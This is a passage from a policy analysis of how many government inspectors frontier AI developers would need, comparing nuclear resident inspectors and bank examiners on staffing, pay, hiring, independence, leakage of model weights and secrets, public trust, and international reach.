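Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. The table applies several ways of staffing inspections to them:

| Arrangement | People per developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents, as at a reactor | 2 | 10 |
| One post covered round the clock | 5 or 6 | 25 to 30 |
| A bank-sized team | 15 to 20 | 75 to 100 |
| New York Fed average, 2014 | 21 | 105 |
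| OCC average, 2018 | 36 | 180 |

The OCC figure is its roughly 720 large-bank examiners divided by the 20 banks they oversaw, so it includes examiners who worked on several banks. The round-the-clock figure of 5.6 is the 8,760 hours in a year divided by the 1,560 that Volgenau's staff expected a resident to spend on site.

Ten residents, two at each of five developers, could follow events there but could not do all the inspecting. The NRC never expected its residents to do that either. The residents would need support from specialists in computer security, biological weapons, model testing and the monitoring of AI agents. With those specialists included, the total staff would probably be much closer to the bank figures.

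A round-the-clock post is harder to justify. AI agents can work all night, which makes the NRC's argument about quiet night shifts weaker at a developer, but an inspector on duty then could follow very few of them. It would make more sense to send serious alerts to an on-call inspector, as long as someone tests that the alerts arrive.

### Can the government hire them?

A hundred people is a small staff for a government, but it may be hard to find that many qualified people in this field. The NRC can recruit from the Navy and the nuclear industry, while most people who understand frontier AI models work for the developers, have worked for them, or want to work for them.

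Wills expects the companies to offer much higher salaries than the government. Salaries at the OCC, which competes with banks for staff, are a rough indication of what a regulator can pay. In January 2018, its rules for departing senior employees applied to those earning at least $164,004, so some of its staff earned at least that much.

Matching industry pay would be affordable. If each inspector cost $1 million a year, a team of 20 would cost $20 million. ARI's plan covers only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, so the team would cost at most a fifth of a developer's training budget. Developers could pay through fees, although GAO warns that funding from regulated firms can threaten a regulator's independence. The larger obstacle is probably political, since Congress would have to let inspectors earn several times as much as other federal employees.

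The government would also have to hire and train people faster than the NRC has. In 2023, the NRC took nearly twice as long to fill an average job as METR took to complete its assessment at Anthropic. If AI inspectors then trained for as long as the early residents did, they would be learning on models that the companies had already replaced.

Keeping them could be just as difficult. From 2015 through 2017, 86 OCC employees reported that they were leaving for a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials, in some cases chief executives. The OCC is supposed to review the recent work of anyone who leaves for a bank they examined, but in three cases it did not.

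Some senior bank examiners must by law wait a year after leaving their job before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI inspectors would still let them immediately join any developer they had not inspected. A rule that covered all developers would better protect their independence, but it would also discourage good applicants because it might rule out most of their potential employers.

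### Could inspectors leak secrets or weights?

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each inspector with access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe, threaten or hack. But most of the checks described above only require inspectors to run the model, which they can do without copying the weights. Inspectors could work on company computers that record what they open, and examine a model's internals only on the developer's premises.

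Those records would also help to supervise the inspectors. Like the door records at Diablo Canyon, they could show whether inspectors had looked at what they reported checking.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector can leave with an idea without copying anything. Rotating inspectors between companies adds to the risk. An inspector who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would know a direct competitor's plans, whereas a nuclear resident who moves to another utility's plant brings mostly useful experience. The regulator could keep inspectors at one company for longer and use outside specialists to check that they stay objective, or it could rotate them and accept some risk of leaks, which developers would have reason to complain about.

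### Would the public trust the companies too much?

People may trust a company's safety too much because government inspectors work in its offices. Banking gives good reason to worry about this. New York Fed teams spent about 90 percent of their hours inside the largest firms in the years around the financial crisis, yet GAO counts weak federal supervision of large banks among the crisis's many causes.

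The regulator could publish what its inspectors examined, what they could not see and which problems the company had not fixed. A report that inspectors examined three of the company's 11 training runs would be more useful than a seal of approval, though less reassuring. Developers would want to remove commercially sensitive details, as Anthropic did from METR's assessment. Khan suggests that developers file complete versions of their own reports with a regulator, who could check whether the public versions left out too much. The same arrangement could work for inspectors' reports.

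### Can inspectors keep up?

It is worthwhile for a nuclear resident inspector to spend a year or two learning a plant because the plant stays much the same for decades. At an AI developer, the models, the tools and even the main safety methods could change in that time. An inspector who used to do research might be out of date within a year of leaving research.

Some of what an inspector learned would stay useful longer, such as who really makes decisions, which managers dislike bad news and how the company behaves when a safety test threatens a release date. The inspector could also leave it to the company to prove that a new method works. Similarly, bank supervisors expect each bank to identify and manage its own risks, and mainly check that it does so well.

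But that approach can become too narrow. The New York Fed concluded from the financial crisis that its teams had to understand how banks made money as well as how they controlled risk. An AI inspector who checked only that the developer had followed its procedures would repeat the Fed's mistake, and the one the NRC made before it had residents. At least some of the specialists would need to be active researchers, perhaps on leave from universities, so they could tell when a procedure no longer made sense.

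### Would the job keep growing, or shrink?

Once inspectors are inside a company, politicians may want them to look into privacy, discrimination, political bias or jobs as well. Wills counts this among the dangers of supervision. Congress could limit inspectors to a short list of severe risks and leave the rest to other agencies. OpenAI's plan covers only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that such a short list is easier to administer, but that nobody knows how to measure two of the four items. The plan also leaves "severe risk" undefined, which would let a future administration expand the inspectors' job without asking Congress.

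The opposite is at least as likely. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, planned to cut the supervision division's staff from nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). In February 2026, the Fed also began reviewing all of its outstanding safety findings at banks, and it will downgrade or close those that do not fit its new principles, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. The NRC cut its inspections and raised its threshold for findings in the same year. AI inspectors might be easier to cut than bank supervisors or NRC inspectors, because they would be new, few in number and unpopular with some very rich companies.

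### What about work in other places and countries?

A developer could train a model in one country, test it in a second and use it in a third. Inspectors at its headquarters might not notice, particularly if a subsidiary did the work. The law could require the developer to give inspectors records from every site it owns or rents. When the developer rents computers, inspectors could also compare its records with the cloud company's bills, an independent source of a kind that resident inspectors at nuclear plants rarely have. This check would not work at data centers the developer owns.

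Bank supervisors have dealt with international firms for decades. The Federal Reserve oversees the American operations of foreign banks and exchanges information with regulators in their home countries, often under written agreements that cover both routine supervision and troubled banks. The American and British testing institutes could make similar arrangements for AI developers. This would work between governments that trust each other, but it would not put an American inspector inside a Chinese developer. American companies would use that as an argument against having inspectors themselves. The argument would be stronger if inspection slowed them down a great deal, which would give the regulator another reason to limit its demands on researchers' time.
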